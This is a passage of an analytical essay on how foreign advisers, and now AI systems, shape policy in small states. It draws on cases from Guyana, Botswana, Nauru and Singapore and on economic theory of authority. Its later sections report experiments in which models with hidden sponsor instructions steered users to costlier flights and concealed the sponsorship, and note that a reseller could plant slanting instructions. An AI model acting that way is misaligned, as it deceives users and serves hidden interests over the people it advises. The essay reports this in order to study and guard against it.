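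*Kemmerer y el Banco de la República. Diarios y documentos*, an edition of Kemmerer's papers from Colombia's central bank, notes that he advised American investors and bankers as well as governments, and became well off from this work. Lenders want a borrower's currency to keep its value, so Kemmerer's standard advice suited both sets of clients while the boom lasted. It suited the borrowers much less in the Depression, when the gold standard prevented them from letting their currencies fall.

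According to the encyclopedia entry *Kemmerer, Edwin Walter (1875–1945)*, governments in most cases invited Kemmerer's missions independently, although the US State Department "heartily approved". It therefore does not follow that American bankers imposed him on these countries. A government that wanted to borrow in New York may have hired him partly because New York bankers trusted him. He also kept recommending the gold standard after the Depression, as its influence and his own were fading, which suggests that he sincerely believed in it. The central banks and comptrollers' offices that the missions set up lasted for decades.

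American advice changed in the 1940s, when Robert Triffin of the US Federal Reserve led a new set of missions to Latin America. *Central bankers as good neighbours* (2009) says these missions rejected the content and style of Kemmerer's, and traces the change partly to Roosevelt's New Deal and a friendlier US policy towards the region. The new approach may well have been better for the countries that received it, but US politics had helped bring it about.

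### Guyana's petroleum laws

Guyana, a small state of about 800,000 people, is a more recent case. ExxonMobil had discovered a very large amount of oil off its coast, but its petroleum laws were decades old. In 2019 the World Bank approved a $20 million loan to help the government prepare, because the country's laws, policies and institutions were, according to the finance ministry, inadequate for a new producer. In February 2020 Guyana's Department of Energy announced that an American law firm, Hunton Andrews Kurth, and a Guyanese firm had won a contract worth about $1.2 million to help rewrite the laws. The work was also meant to include mentoring for Guyanese government lawyers.

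Hunton Andrews Kurth had acted for ExxonMobil for 40 years. Urgewald, a German environmental and human rights group that opposes the drilling altogether, drew attention to the connection in *World Bank funds ExxonMobil's go-to law firm to revise Petroleum law*, citing a legal directory that listed ExxonMobil as a regular client. The Guardian covered the story in March, and in May Kaieteur News (2020), a Guyanese daily, reported that the firm was also a registered lobbyist for ExxonMobil in the United States.

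The World Bank said in its defence that it had reviewed the procurement and found no problems with the process, according to Stabroek News' *World Bank under fire over hiring of law firm with Exxon ties*. ExxonMobil called any suggestion of impropriety baseless, and the law firm declined to comment, citing client confidentiality. Urgewald (2020) replied in a letter to the Bank's German director that the Bank's procurement rules prohibit hiring consultants for work that conflicts with their obligations to other past or present clients. In its reported statement, the Bank did not explain how it had applied that rule.

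A fuller defence is that lawyers who understand oil contracts have often learned about them by working for oil companies, so banning everyone with such clients could leave a government with few experts to choose from. But this better supports hiring a firm that has worked for some other oil company than hiring the long-standing lawyers of the one that dominates Guyana's industry.

On 2 June the firm told Kaieteur News that it had done no legal work for the government and had told the government in March that it would not take the job. Wilburg (2020), who reported this for the newspaper, notes that the energy department's director, Mark Bynoe, was asked about the firm at a press conference in May and did not mention a withdrawal. Bretton Woods Project's *CSOs raise concerns about conflict of interest* adds that, according to Urgewald, neither the Bank nor the government had confirmed the firm's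 account.

Since the firm says it did no work, the case shows a conflict of interest and a failure to deal with it, but not a biased law. A second contract in the same programme comes closer to showing bias in the policy itself. Michael Warner, a consultant whom ExxonMobil had paid to run its centre for local suppliers in Guyana, was hired to finish the government's policy on how much oil companies must use Guyanese workers and businesses. Urgewald, relying on Kaieteur News, says Warner's revised draft would have kept the companies' reports confidential except for a summary, and that two earlier drafts by a Trinidadian expert had no such provision. The timing suggests that Warner may have introduced the provision to the companies' benefit, though officials could have asked for it themselves.

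The law firm's contract also shows that an adviser's incentives depend on more than who pays for the advice. The money came from a loan that Guyana would have to repay, although the Guardian described the funding as a grant. If it was a loan, Guyana was ultimately the paying client. But an adviser has more reason to please a client it expects to keep, and Guyana was paying for about a year of work, while ExxonMobil had been a client for four decades and might be one for decades more.

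### The Tony Blair Institute

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a non-profit founded by the former British prime minister, advises governments in at least 45 countries. According to *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025), Larry Ellison's personal foundation has given or pledged the institute at least £257 million since 2021. Ellison founded Oracle, which sells databases and cloud computing to governments. The investigative newsrooms Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale interviewed 29 current and former institute staff for the investigation, most of them anonymously.

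Many of these people said the money had changed the institute's advice. One described being pulled into "what felt a lot like tech sales". Another said Oracle employees set up meetings with institute staff to look for opportunities in the countries they advised. Two recalled that sections on risks began to disappear from their draft reports. Agência Pública's *Inside Tony Blair's Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine*, a longer account of the same investigation, draws on more than a dozen former employees who had worked on advice to nine countries in the Global South. It says that officials in Kenya heard about Oracle so often that they joked about "uncle Larry". Some staff also worried that governments would become tied to systems that were free at first. Rwanda has complained publicly about the cost of Oracle.

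The institute denies the central charge, saying that it and Oracle are separate entities, that it does not advocate for the commercial interests of Oracle or any other technology company, and that the government alone chooses suppliers. Its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, said that the institute ringfences donations and has no conflict of interest. The reporters do not suggest that anyone broke the law.

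Anonymous former employees may have grievances, so the documents deserve more weight. The institute's financial records show that it gave technology-related support in a fifth of the countries it worked with in 2020 and in more than four-fifths in 2022. That fits the former employees' account, but the pandemic also pushed many governments towards digital services in those years. A paper the institute published in 2024 found "good reasons" to build Britain's new health records on a system run by Oracle and criticised using one run by a rival, Palantir. One of the most striking examples, a draft AI policy for Ethiopia that proposed testing self-driving cars in a country close to civil war, fits less well because the institute wrote it in 2020, before the foundation's large donations began. The institute was evidently already enthusiastic about technology, and a funder may get more from supporting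 people who already agree with it than from trying to persuade others.

None of the countries in these accounts is a small state, and no one has traced a failed policy to the institute's advice on Oracle. But a client government would find it hard to detect this kind of slant, because each recommendation to digitise a service might be defensible, and the bias would lie in how often the adviser recommended technology.

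The institute now wants to supply AI tools itself. In *Blair bids to build own AI tools to rival Palantir* (2026), Geoghegan, Bulman and Ramalho da Silva reported that it had set up an "AI Incubator" to build products for governments on top of existing language models. Insiders described a "delivery dashboard" to advise leaders on decisions and a "policy black box" that would take in all of a government's policies and return a proposal. Neither was finished, and one former employee said the products existed only on PowerPoint slides. The institute reportedly planned to sell them to governments, especially in the Gulf. It declined to comment.

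Sources told Geoghegan and colleagues that Ellison was going to fund the incubator but decided against it, so these tools are not simply an Oracle project. They would still add a layer between a government and the source of its advice. One company would train the language model, and the institute, which has its own donors, would write the instructions and choose the documents it uses. A minister reading a proposal produced this way could not tell which of them had shaped it. Beeban Kidron, a member of the British House of Lords and a critic of the institute, makes a related objection to black-box policymaking, which is that politicians are supposed to think through their policies and take responsibility for the consequences.

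### Where an AI provider has a stake

In Guyana, ExxonMobil had an enormous interest in the laws the advisers were to write. An AI company has no comparable interest in most of what a small finance ministry decides. It gains nothing if an island charges 50 cents a litre in fuel duty instead of 40. Its system may lean one way for other reasons, and researchers have measured such leanings, but there is little reason to expect a deliberate slant on questions like this. If b is close to zero, the theory supports taking the advice, as long as the system has the facts.

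The provider of an AI system has a stake in how a government taxes foreign digital companies, where it requires public data to be stored, how it regulates AI and whether it buys more of it. The government of the provider's home country also has interests, for example in trade talks. A small state could reasonably use an AI system for advice on fuel duty and seek other advice on a digital tax. It would have to keep track of the subjects on which the provider has a stake, because a provider can acquire new investors or lines of business. It would also need to know who else helped build the system, since a consultancy that builds a product on someone else's model has clients with their own interests.

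Undisclosed interests may be harder to discover in software than in a law firm. Journalists and campaigners found Hunton Andrews Kurth's connections in a legal directory and a lobbying register, but no register records a hidden instruction to favour one supplier. Software is easier to experiment on, though. A ministry could give an AI system two bids for a database contract, swap the suppliers' names and repeat the question many times to see whether the system favours one name regardless of the bid. It would need to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model, and the test would reveal only biases that someone had thought to look for.

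## The view that the client matters more than the adviser

Swapping two suppliers' names to test an AI system is useful only if an official thinks of doing it and a minister acts on the result. On another view of foreign advice, such officials and ministers matter more than the adviser. The same kind of adviser has helped one government and harmed another, so the outcome must depend on whether somebody in the government can set the question, refuse the answer and dismiss the adviser. If so, a small state should worry less about which AI system it uses than about who in the ministry will read its output.

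### Seers and Hirschman on visiting economists

Dudley Seers, a British development economist, published *Why Visiting Economists Fail* in 1962. According to Gerald Meier, who worked with him, Seers argued that visitors often fail because they cannot judge how a society works or what its administration can carry out. In his 1960s writing, Seers also warned against uncritically applying ideas from rich industrial countries to poorer ones. He thought economists were of very little use in poorer countries until they had worked on those countries' problems for many years.

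Seers still held this view in February 1978, when a Sri Lankan magazine published an interview with him titled *Developments on the Economic Scene*. He told the interviewer, Susantha Goonatilake, that visiting economists could add very little to the work of local ones. They might act as catalysts, or as "legitimisers" of views that a local economist would find it politically unwise to express. Seers was then in Sri Lanka with a team of economists advising the government, and he kept accepting such work until his last mission, to Fiji. He presumably thought that even a marginal contribution could be worth making.

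A visiting adviser can legitimise a view only if somebody in the government already holds it. That person might be a junior economist with a good idea that the minister will not accept from a subordinate, or a minister who wants cover for a bad idea. The adviser's report could look the same in either case.

The American economist Albert Hirschman went to Colombia in 1952 to advise its new planning council. The World Bank had recommended him, but his contract was with the Colombian government. In *A Dissenter's Confession* (1984), Hirschman recalls that he wanted to learn about the economy by working on particular problems, but the Bank's headquarters wanted him to write a national plan with targets for investment, saving, growth and foreign aid. Experts could supposedly calculate these targets from standard ratios without studying the country closely. Hirschman resisted, partly because no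 Colombian knew how to do an exercise that was supposed to be crucial to the country's future.

Hirschman later wrote of a "visiting-economist syndrome", the habit of giving peremptory advice based on universal principles after the briefest acquaintance with the "patient". But he also blamed the clients. Colombians treated foreign advisers as magicians and liked to say that in the tropics they did everything the wrong way round, which the advisers took literally. A government that believes it does everything wrong cannot tell an adviser which local practices work, and it has trouble learning from its own experience.

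Colombia's airlines performed better than its roads. Hirschman argues in *A Dissenter's Confession* that this is because a badly maintained aircraft may crash, which puts strong pressure on people to maintain it, while a neglected road only gets slowly worse. Economic advice is more like the road, because a ministry can commission poor studies for years before anyone notices the damage. The pressure to do better therefore has to come from someone who reads the studies critically.

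Hirschman was a foreign adviser too, and Bianchi (2011), in *Visiting-economists through Hirschman's eyes*, asks whether he was immune to the syndrome. Hirschman partly conceded that he was not, noting the irony that he had rejected other people's general theories and come home from Colombia with one of his own. The complaint continued after the 1950s. Lepenies (2015), in *Accounting for the visiting economist syndrome*, says critics have made it "time and again" about experts in development aid.

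### How an adviser comes to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analyses when real authority passes from a boss to a better-informed subordinate. The reasoning also fits a minister and an adviser. Each investigates a decision and may or may not learn enough to judge it. A minister who learns enough picks the project that is best for the country, while one who doesn't will accept an informed adviser's recommendation, because picking blindly could be much worse. If neither learns enough, nothing goes ahead.

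The adviser therefore decides whenever it is informed and the minister is not. If e is the adviser's chance of being informed and E is the minister's, this happens with probability e × (1 − E). If the adviser is informed 90 per cent of the time and the minister 10 per cent, the adviser makes 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of decisions. If a minister with the same legal powers is informed half the time, the adviser's share falls to 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent.

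The cost of this depends on how far their interests differ. Suppose the best project would be worth $10 million to the country, and the adviser's favourite would be worth either $6 million or $9 million on average. Leaving out the cost of becoming informed, Aghion and Tirole's formula gives these results:

| Minister informed | Adviser settles | Neither informed | Average gain, favourite worth $6 million | Average gain, favourite worth $9 million |
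|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 81% | 9% | $5.86 million | $8.29 million |
| 50% of the time | 45% | 5% | $7.70 million | $9.05 million |

A government gains more from better knowledge inside the ministry when the outside adviser's interests are further from the country's. That knowledge adds $1.84 million per decision when the option the adviser prefers is worth $6 million, but only $0.76 million when that option is worth $9 million and the adviser's interests are closer to the country's.

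Close supervision of a good adviser can do harm, however, because an adviser that expects the minister to overrule it has less reason to do the work. If the adviser's favourite is worth $6 million, a better-informed minister still gets better results unless the adviser's chance of being informed drops from 90 per cent to below about 29 per cent. If it is worth $9 million, a drop to below 73 per cent is enough to cancel the gain.

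Aghion and Tirole also show that overload and urgency shift real authority to the subordinate, because a boss with too many decisions or too little time learns less about each one. Their example is the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept a thesis if they took no interest in it before it arrived. A minister who first hears about a loan when the adviser's report reaches the cabinet is in much the same position.

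### Botswana's finance ministry

Botswana became independent in 1966 with roughly 550,000 people, and it remained a small state until the 1990s. It had very few graduates. Nordås, Sekgoma and Somolekae (1998), in *Managing good fortune*, an evaluation for Norway's foreign ministry, mention counts of 22 and six, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Botswana's Economy* gives 90. In 1965 Batswana, as the country's citizens are called, held 24 of the 184 professional and administrative posts in the civil service, or 13 per cent. (The evaluation's text gives 27.5 per cent, but in its own table that is the share for all 1,000 officers, including technical staff.)

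Foreign experts in Africa usually worked as advisers, each paired with a local "counterpart" who was supposed to learn the job. Botswana's government thought it could not afford two people for one job, so it put foreigners into ordinary posts, mostly in middle management, where they drafted budgets and appraised projects under the same rules as everyone else. They had contracts with the government and answered to it first and to the donor second, according to *Taking Charge of Technical Cooperation* (Land 2002).

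The government gave the top posts to Batswana first, so that citizens would make the policy decisions even while foreigners did most of the analysis. A Motswana (the singular of Batswana) became accountant general in 1977 and another became director of economic affairs in 1978. Below them, the change took decades:

| Year | Foreigners in the budget unit | Foreigners in economic affairs |
|---|---|---|
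| 1977 | 16 of the 19 people in post | 11 of 21 |
| 1987–88 | All ten finance officers | In the planning unit, both principal economists and all ten senior economists |
| 1993–94 | The head and all five finance officers | Two economists |
| 1996 | The head and four finance officers | One chief economist |

This was a deliberate policy. The first president, Seretse Khama, told civil servants in 1967 that the government would not sacrifice efficiency for localisation (replacing foreigners with citizens). Many Batswana thought this policy went too far. Some told Nordås and colleagues that the government had not pushed localisation hard enough because it knew it could always hire abroad. By 1989, resentment of the foreigners' higher pay was growing.

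The ministry controlled outsiders mainly through the national plan. Every project had to be in the plan, which parliament approved, and the ministry rejected projects that the available staff could not carry out. No other ministry could sign an agreement with a donor. The government preferred to negotiate with donors one at a time because it thought meeting them as a group would weaken its position. Land adds that the government turned down aid when the drawbacks seemed greater than the benefits.

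Botswana also set up its own central bank and currency in 1975–76 against the IMF's advice. It declined to use import barriers to build up industry, although donors favoured this at the time. Its customs union with South Africa would have made such barriers difficult anyway. With hindsight, Nordås and colleagues judge that the government's approach served the country better than the donors' would have. A former foreign official told them he had always known that Batswana took the final decisions. This is one insider's recollection, but the currency decision supports it.

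The ministry made mistakes too. Botswana invested in a huge copper and nickel mine on the advice of donors and mining companies, and with their money. The mine became a financial disaster when prices collapsed in the 1970s. The government was still subsidising it two decades later, which it could afford because diamond revenue had arrived.

A less visible failure concerned how to invest the diamond money. Botswana ran large surpluses for years, and this was one of the most important questions it faced. Nordås and colleagues found that donors largely ignored it in their advice, because countries that receive aid rarely have surpluses. They suggest, "somewhat speculatively", that officials also held back from raising it because donors would hardly support a country that was exporting capital. If they are right, the ministry let its advisers' interests limit what it asked about, even though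 it was good at rejecting their advice.

### Singapore and Mauritius

In 1960 the United Nations sent Albert Winsemius, a Dutch economist, to Singapore to lead a team studying its industrial prospects. Singapore had about 1.6 million people, slightly too many to count as a small state. By Seers's standards, Winsemius should have failed. The HEAD Foundation's *Winsemius in Singapore's Economic History* (2017), the notice for a public talk, describes the two missions of 1960–61 as "extremely modest" and the first team as poorly assembled. It says Winsemius knew nothing about Singapore except that it was "going down the drain". Yet the government quickly put the advice into its 1961 development plan.

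Winsemius then had time to learn. He was chief economic adviser until 1984 and visited twice a year for about three weeks (National Library Board, 2009). Between visits, the senior civil servant at the trade ministry sent him regular reports. The government was in effect training its adviser, and it could have ended the arrangement at any time.

Singapore's government had also decided much of what it wanted before Winsemius came. James Puthucheary, who expected to run the new Economic Development Board, recalls in *Early 1961: Establishment of the Economic Development Board* that the government brought in another adviser, from Israel, to help set it up. Both advisers thought the board should be a private enterprise. Goh Keng Swee, the finance minister, was enthusiastic and already had a "deep belief in private enterprise", which Puthucheary did not share. Winsemius may therefore have served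 partly to legitimise Goh's side of an internal argument.

Singapore's governing party gives a different account in Petir's *7 excerpts from DPM Heng's speech at launch of book* (2022), which says the advice went against conventional wisdom and attributes the founders' decision to take it to their conviction and openness. The party has an obvious interest in praising its founders, but on either account the government made the important choice.

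Mauritius, a small state in the Indian Ocean, seems at first to have prospered by ignoring an adviser. James Meade, a British economist who later won a Nobel prize, studied the island for its colonial government and published a gloomy report in 1961. The population was growing very fast, the economy depended on sugar, and Meade feared that mass unemployment would inflame ethnic tensions. He recommended family planning, emigration, wage restraint and more industries that employed many workers.

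In 1970, two years after independence, Mauritius created an export processing zone, which gave tax and customs privileges to factories that sold their goods abroad. Clothing firms hired tens of thousands of people, many of them women, and by the late 1980s employers were short of workers. Preferential access to European markets helped both the factories and the sugar estates.

The Mauritian government still used the parts of Meade's advice it could, added an idea borrowed partly from East Asia, and did not treat his gloomy forecast as settled. Family planning spread, and the fertility rate roughly halved in two decades. The new factories also employed many workers at low wages, much as he had wanted. His forecast looks bad today partly because it described what would happen if nobody acted.

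### Nauru's phosphate money

Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, became independent in 1968 with a large deposit of phosphate, which farmers use as fertiliser. In 1975 its income per person was the second highest in the world, after Saudi Arabia's. By 2004 it had about 11,000 people, and receivers had taken over its office tower in Melbourne.

Helen Hughes, an Australian economist who had advised Nauru's leaders before independence, estimated the country's losses in *From Riches to Rags* (2004). Nauru had exported phosphate worth $3.6 billion in 2000 dollars. Hughes assumed that production costs took 30 per cent of this and private and public consumption another 20 per cent, leaving $1.8 billion to invest. At a return of 7 per cent a year, this would have grown to more than $8 billion, or nearly $4 million per family. Hughes estimated that the communal assets were actually worth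 $30 million at best.

These assumptions are generous, because spending only 20 per cent would have given each Nauruan about $2,600 a year for everything, including schools and hospitals, and 7 per cent after inflation is a high return. At a 3 per cent return, Hughes's yearly export figures produce about $3.5 billion. That is still dozens of times what Nauru had left, even counting the US$63 million it expected by February 2005 from selling its Australian property (RNZ, *Call for probe into Nauru demise*, 2005).

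One explanation is that bad advisers ruined Nauru. Sellers and agents grossly overcharged its government for buildings in Melbourne, and local property firms that knew about these deals did not warn it. The government also followed advice to put $60 million into dubious bank instruments through a law firm, and one of the firm's partners disappeared with $6 million. When the money ran short, other advisers suggested that the island become a tax haven. It registered more than 450 shell banks, and in 2002 the US Treasury named it a money-laundering concern.

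The other explanation is that Nauru had good advice and refused it. After independence a Sydney consultancy, Philip Shrapnel & Co, began a cautious investment programme, and everyone involved understood that the phosphate would run out. Hughes's *Way out for poor little rich island*, published by the Centre for Independent Studies, says that Nauru "refused sound professional advice" and wasted its income. The government itself chose to keep running a national airline that, by her estimate, lost between $40 million and $80 million a year.

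Hughes had helped find the Sydney consultancy, so she had a reason to think its advice was sound. She also overstates the case in places. She claims in the article that cautious investment would have left each of 8,000 people with at least $15 million. That is $120 billion, about 15 times her other estimate. Nobody can divide the blame precisely, because the government's accounts were years out of date. In 2005 Hughes was still calling for forensic accountants to find out where the money had gone.

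The two explanations are compatible. Nauru's leaders had full power to refuse advice, and they used it to reject cautious advisers. Hughes alleges that promoters offered politicians and officials kickbacks. If so, some of the people choosing the adviser gained from choosing badly, and making them more capable would not have helped Nauruans. Meier similarly argues, in explaining why governments ignore economists even when economists agree, that an adviser who assumes politicians want what is best for the public will often misjudge them.

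### How well the view survives the cases

It is easy to call a government capable once its country has become rich. Writers study Botswana and Singapore because they succeeded, and then find signs of good judgement in their finance ministries. A fair test would rate governments before they received the advice and include those that had strong ministries but still failed. Land reports that many other African countries had planning structures like Botswana's that collapsed.

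Nordås and colleagues compared Botswana with other countries to try to explain its growth. Botswana was below average on education and about average on quality of government. Based on the factors that usually drive growth, it should have grown at about the average African rate after 1975. They tentatively attribute its faster growth to an unusually long mineral boom. Singapore had its own advantage, a port on one of the world's busiest shipping routes.

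Diamonds may also explain why Botswana could refuse advice. Aid fell from 45 per cent of government spending in 1973 to 5 per cent in 1993, and donors have little influence over a government that can fund itself. Nordås and colleagues ask whether aid worked in Botswana "because Botswana did not really need it". However, the government defied the IMF over its currency in the mid-1970s, when aid was still a large part of its budget, although diamond mining had already begun.

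Comparing Botswana with Nauru gives better evidence for the view than Botswana's growth rate does. Both countries had minerals, so minerals cannot explain why Botswana put about 40 per cent of its accumulated mineral income into foreign assets while Nauru lost nearly everything it had saved. A long diamond boom made saving easier for Botswana, and phosphate prices fell sharply after 1975, but Nauru had already been rich for years by then.

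Size is a harder problem. The seven divisions of Botswana's finance ministry for which there are figures had 357 posts in 1977. The same number in Nauru would be one post for every 31 people, including children. Nauru employed about 1,600 public servants at the peak, but it lacked people with the right training. The American economist Arnold Harberger, whom Meier cites, estimated that in a developing country of 6 million people, fewer than 12,000 would be over 40 and have any higher education. At that ratio, Nauru would have about 22 people to fill all the senior posts in government, business and the schools. The ratio dates from the 1980s and is only a rough guide, but a state this small clearly could not copy Botswana's ministry, even with foreigners in the middle ranks.

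A small government may not need a large ministry to protect itself from bad advice. Tuvalu has about as many people as Nauru and far fewer natural resources, but Helen Hughes considered it much better managed. Part of the reason may be the Tuvalu Trust Fund, which Tuvalu and its donors set up in 1987. Donor governments have seats on its board, and Tuvalu can withdraw money only when the fund has kept its value after inflation. These rules protect the money from both bad advisers and careless ministers. But they do so by limiting the client's freedom, which is a difficulty for the view that the client should be made stronger.

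Being able to refuse advice is also different from being able to judge it. Hastings Banda, who ruled Malawi for three decades, said he accepted advice from experts "only when their advice agrees with my own ideas". Meier treats this as partly bluster, since Malawi, which is much larger than a small state, had good economists in its government. A leader who really followed Banda's rule would be safe from misleading advice on subjects he already understood, but no adviser could correct his mistakes on other subjects.

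### Questioning and refusing an AI adviser

A finance ministry that asks an AI system how to pay for a larger port will probably get a list of loans and fees. If it asks what else the same money could do, it may find that repairing the existing port is enough. An official has to think to ask the second question, or at least to ask what the ministry has overlooked. AI might help by suggesting comparisons. Botswana had the same problem of surplus income as the small oil exporters, and a system that draws on writing about both could point out the similarity that donors missed. But if the official describes the country only as an African aid recipient, the system may well repeat what donors usually tell aid recipients.

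Refusing an AI system's answer is much easier than refusing advice was for Botswana, because it doesn't offend a donor or send a mission home. The minister can reject a paper and ask for another within minutes, but this also makes Banda's rule easy to follow. A minister who wants a stadium can reword the question until the system produces a case for one, then present the result as independent analysis. A human adviser might refuse to sign it, or resign. The ministry could guard against this by keeping every version of the question and answer, so that an auditor can see how many attempts it took.

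Aghion and Tirole's formula also implies that a better AI system increases the adviser's share of decisions unless the minister also becomes better informed. Suppose a minister is informed 10 per cent of the time, and a new system raises the adviser's chance of being informed from 50 to 90 per cent. The adviser's share of decisions then rises from 45 to 81 per cent. The decisions may well improve, but to keep the adviser's share at 45 per cent, the minister would have to be informed 50 per cent of the time.

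The ministry can try to use the AI system to build its own knowledge, for example by having it explain a consultant's report to an official. If the official can follow and check each step of the explanation, the ministry has gained that knowledge. If the official only reads a summary and trusts it, some of the consultant's real authority has passed to the AI system.

A minister who knows very little can still use a veto well. Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed boss may refuse to approve anything until the subordinate supplies verifiable evidence that rules out a harmful option. For a port loan, the minister could demand a spreadsheet showing that the government can repay even if cargo grows at half the forecast rate, and have an official test it by changing the numbers. A well-written paragraph saying that the loan is affordable would not be enough. This protects the government only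 against risks that someone has already identified.

Officials who start thinking about a subject only when the AI system's paper arrives will find it hard not to accept the paper, like the members who joined the thesis jury late. They could first write down their own rough estimate, which might take an afternoon, and then ask the system to explain the difference. They have less reason to worry about supervising too closely than they would with a human adviser, because software does not work less hard when its users often overrule it.

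A ministry with four economists cannot do this for forty decisions a year. Aghion and Tirole's analysis suggests keeping control where the stakes are high and the adviser's interests differ most from the country's, and deferring to the adviser elsewhere. For a very small island, that might mean keeping control of two or three large loans, the rules for its trust fund and the terms on which it sells fishing rights. None of this would have protected Nauruans from leaders who profited from a bad investment. They needed somebody who could block the investment on the public's behalf after the minister had approved it, such as a parliament with up-to-date accounts.

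## Whose interests shape what an AI system recommends?

A parliament that asks why a minister signed a bad loan may learn that an AI system wrote the advice. It would then need to know who influenced the system. The candidates include the people who wrote its training text, the provider, advertisers, any consultant who resold the system, and the minister who typed the question. Some of them may have slanted the advice without knowing it.

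### Text from larger and richer countries

Language models learn from text that contains far more about the American economy than about Tuvalu's, which can slant their advice even if nobody intends it. Economists often advise governments to replace import duties with a value-added tax, partly because duties shelter inefficient local producers. But on an island that makes no cars, a duty on cars shelters no local producers and works much like a sales tax, and customs officers at a single port can collect it. A model that repeats the usual advice could lead the island to build a complicated tax system it does not need.

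Training text also contains more writing from groups that can afford to produce it. Technology companies and their trade associations can pay for studies of the taxes that would affect them, while a ministry with four economists publishes very little. A model could therefore absorb the companies' arguments without its provider deciding that it should.

Experiments on shopping advice suggest how this might work. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models favour established brands, possibly because those brands appear more often in their training text. A challenger could overcome the advantage with authoritative language that cost nothing to write, such as a made-up claim of clinical evidence. This was worth as much as an extra 0.17 points in the product's rating.

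When a government uses AI to check a consultant's port study, a famous firm's name or a phrase such as "independently verified" might make the system less critical. An official could test for this by removing both, uploading the study again and seeing whether the verdict changes.

A ministry can also test how accurately a model answers questions about the ministry's own country. It could write 50 questions from its statistics, such as last year's fuel imports or the current duty on vehicles, and ask the same questions about New Zealand for comparison. Some questions should have no public answer. If a model confidently supplies one of Tuvalu's unpublished GDP estimates, for example, the figure is either invented or taken from somewhere else. The ministry could also check whether the errors are random or consistently lean towards a larger country's figures, since a consistent lean would bias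 the advice as well as make it unreliable.

### What the providers' rules promise

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers "for user benefit and not revenue". The company also promises never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. One of the Spec's three stated goals is to maintain "OpenAI's license to operate", although OpenAI says these goals are not direct instructions to the model.

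OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

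Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own rules in January 2026 in an 84-page "constitution". Mor, Abend and colleagues explain in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that OpenAI wrote its Spec mainly for people to read, whereas Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude. The Decoder reports that the constitution names three parties whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the people who use them. Claude has to balance their competing interests.

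When a minister asks either company's model for advice, the minister is the user. The citizens who will pay the tax or repay the loan cannot give the model instructions. OpenAI's rules do include them through care, one of the five values, which involves attention to the circumstances of people the model's work affects. But the company decides how much weight that should have against what the user wants.

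Published rules do give a foreign government a basis for complaint. OpenAI says that publishing how its models should behave helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". If a ministry found that ChatGPT favoured OpenAI in a procurement paper, it could point to the commitment on revenue, and the company would have to admit a fault, dispute the evidence or change the rule. OpenAI has also released tests of how well its models follow the Spec.

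However, the Spec describes what OpenAI wants from its models, and the company acknowledges that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect" it. Training may lag behind revisions to the Spec, teach the model something by accident, or fail to cover a fairly unusual situation, such as a question about a tiny country's fishing licences. The Spec also covers only the model, not other parts of the product, such as memory and monitoring, which can affect what the user sees.

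The company can also change the rules when it likes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records another revision on 18 August, ten weeks before the October one. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI has pledged to be open about changes to a separate set of operating principles. Such notice is useful, but it gives a foreign government no right to object. In Bovens's terms, the company has explained its conduct without accepting that government as a forum that can judge it.

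### Advertising and sponsored answers

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026. A sponsor's influence on an answer is harder to recognise than an advertisement beside it. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), which models how a platform should combine advertising with subscriptions, gives the example of a sponsored comparison that favours a product less suited to the user.

The platform in that analysis still needs to give people a reason to pay for its more expensive plans. Providers therefore have some incentive to keep advertising out of those plans, which would protect a ministry with a paid contract better than an official who uses a free account at home.

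In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a company's interests conflict with a user's. They gave 23 models the role of a travel assistant. Hidden instructions encouraged the assistant to favour three sponsoring airlines but did not require it. A user then asked for help choosing between two flights with similar schedules, and the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsors at random so that a model's existing bias for or against an airline would not affect the result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

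Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83 per cent of the time, GPT-5.1 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus 28 per cent. Rewording the hidden instructions made no significant difference.

In another experiment, the user asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. The models often brought up a sponsored alternative, and on average they left out the sponsorship in 65 per cent of those cases. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights. Claude 4.5 Opus never hid the price and almost never praised the sponsored flight more highly, but it nearly always failed to disclose the sponsorship. A minister could check every figure in such an answer and still not learn about the sponsorship.

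General quality tests are also unlikely to reveal the problem. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to include advertisements lowered their scores on some benchmarks by only about 2 per cent. A system could therefore be excellent at economics and still steer users towards a sponsor.

These experiments show what models do when someone gives them a commercial reason to favour one option in a consumer purchase. They do not show that any provider sells influence over advice to governments. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) asks whether payment from a political party or the views of a model's owners might affect the model's answers.

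### Instructions from a reseller or consultant

The hidden instructions in the flight experiments came from the business that had deployed the model. A consultant who builds a policy tool for finance ministries would be in the same position. The consultant could add a sentence about preferred suppliers without the model provider knowing, and that might be enough to slant the tool. OpenAI's promise about hidden instructions covers OpenAI's own products, and the company lets developers override many of its default rules. The Tony Blair Institute would have this kind of control over the AI tools it has been planning.

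The exact instruction strongly affects how a model presents sponsored options. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models that had sponsored books among their options but no instruction to persuade described them in the same way as the others. Models told to persuade used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often. They also wrote longer descriptions of those books and added more warnings about the alternatives, but they rarely stated outright falsehoods.

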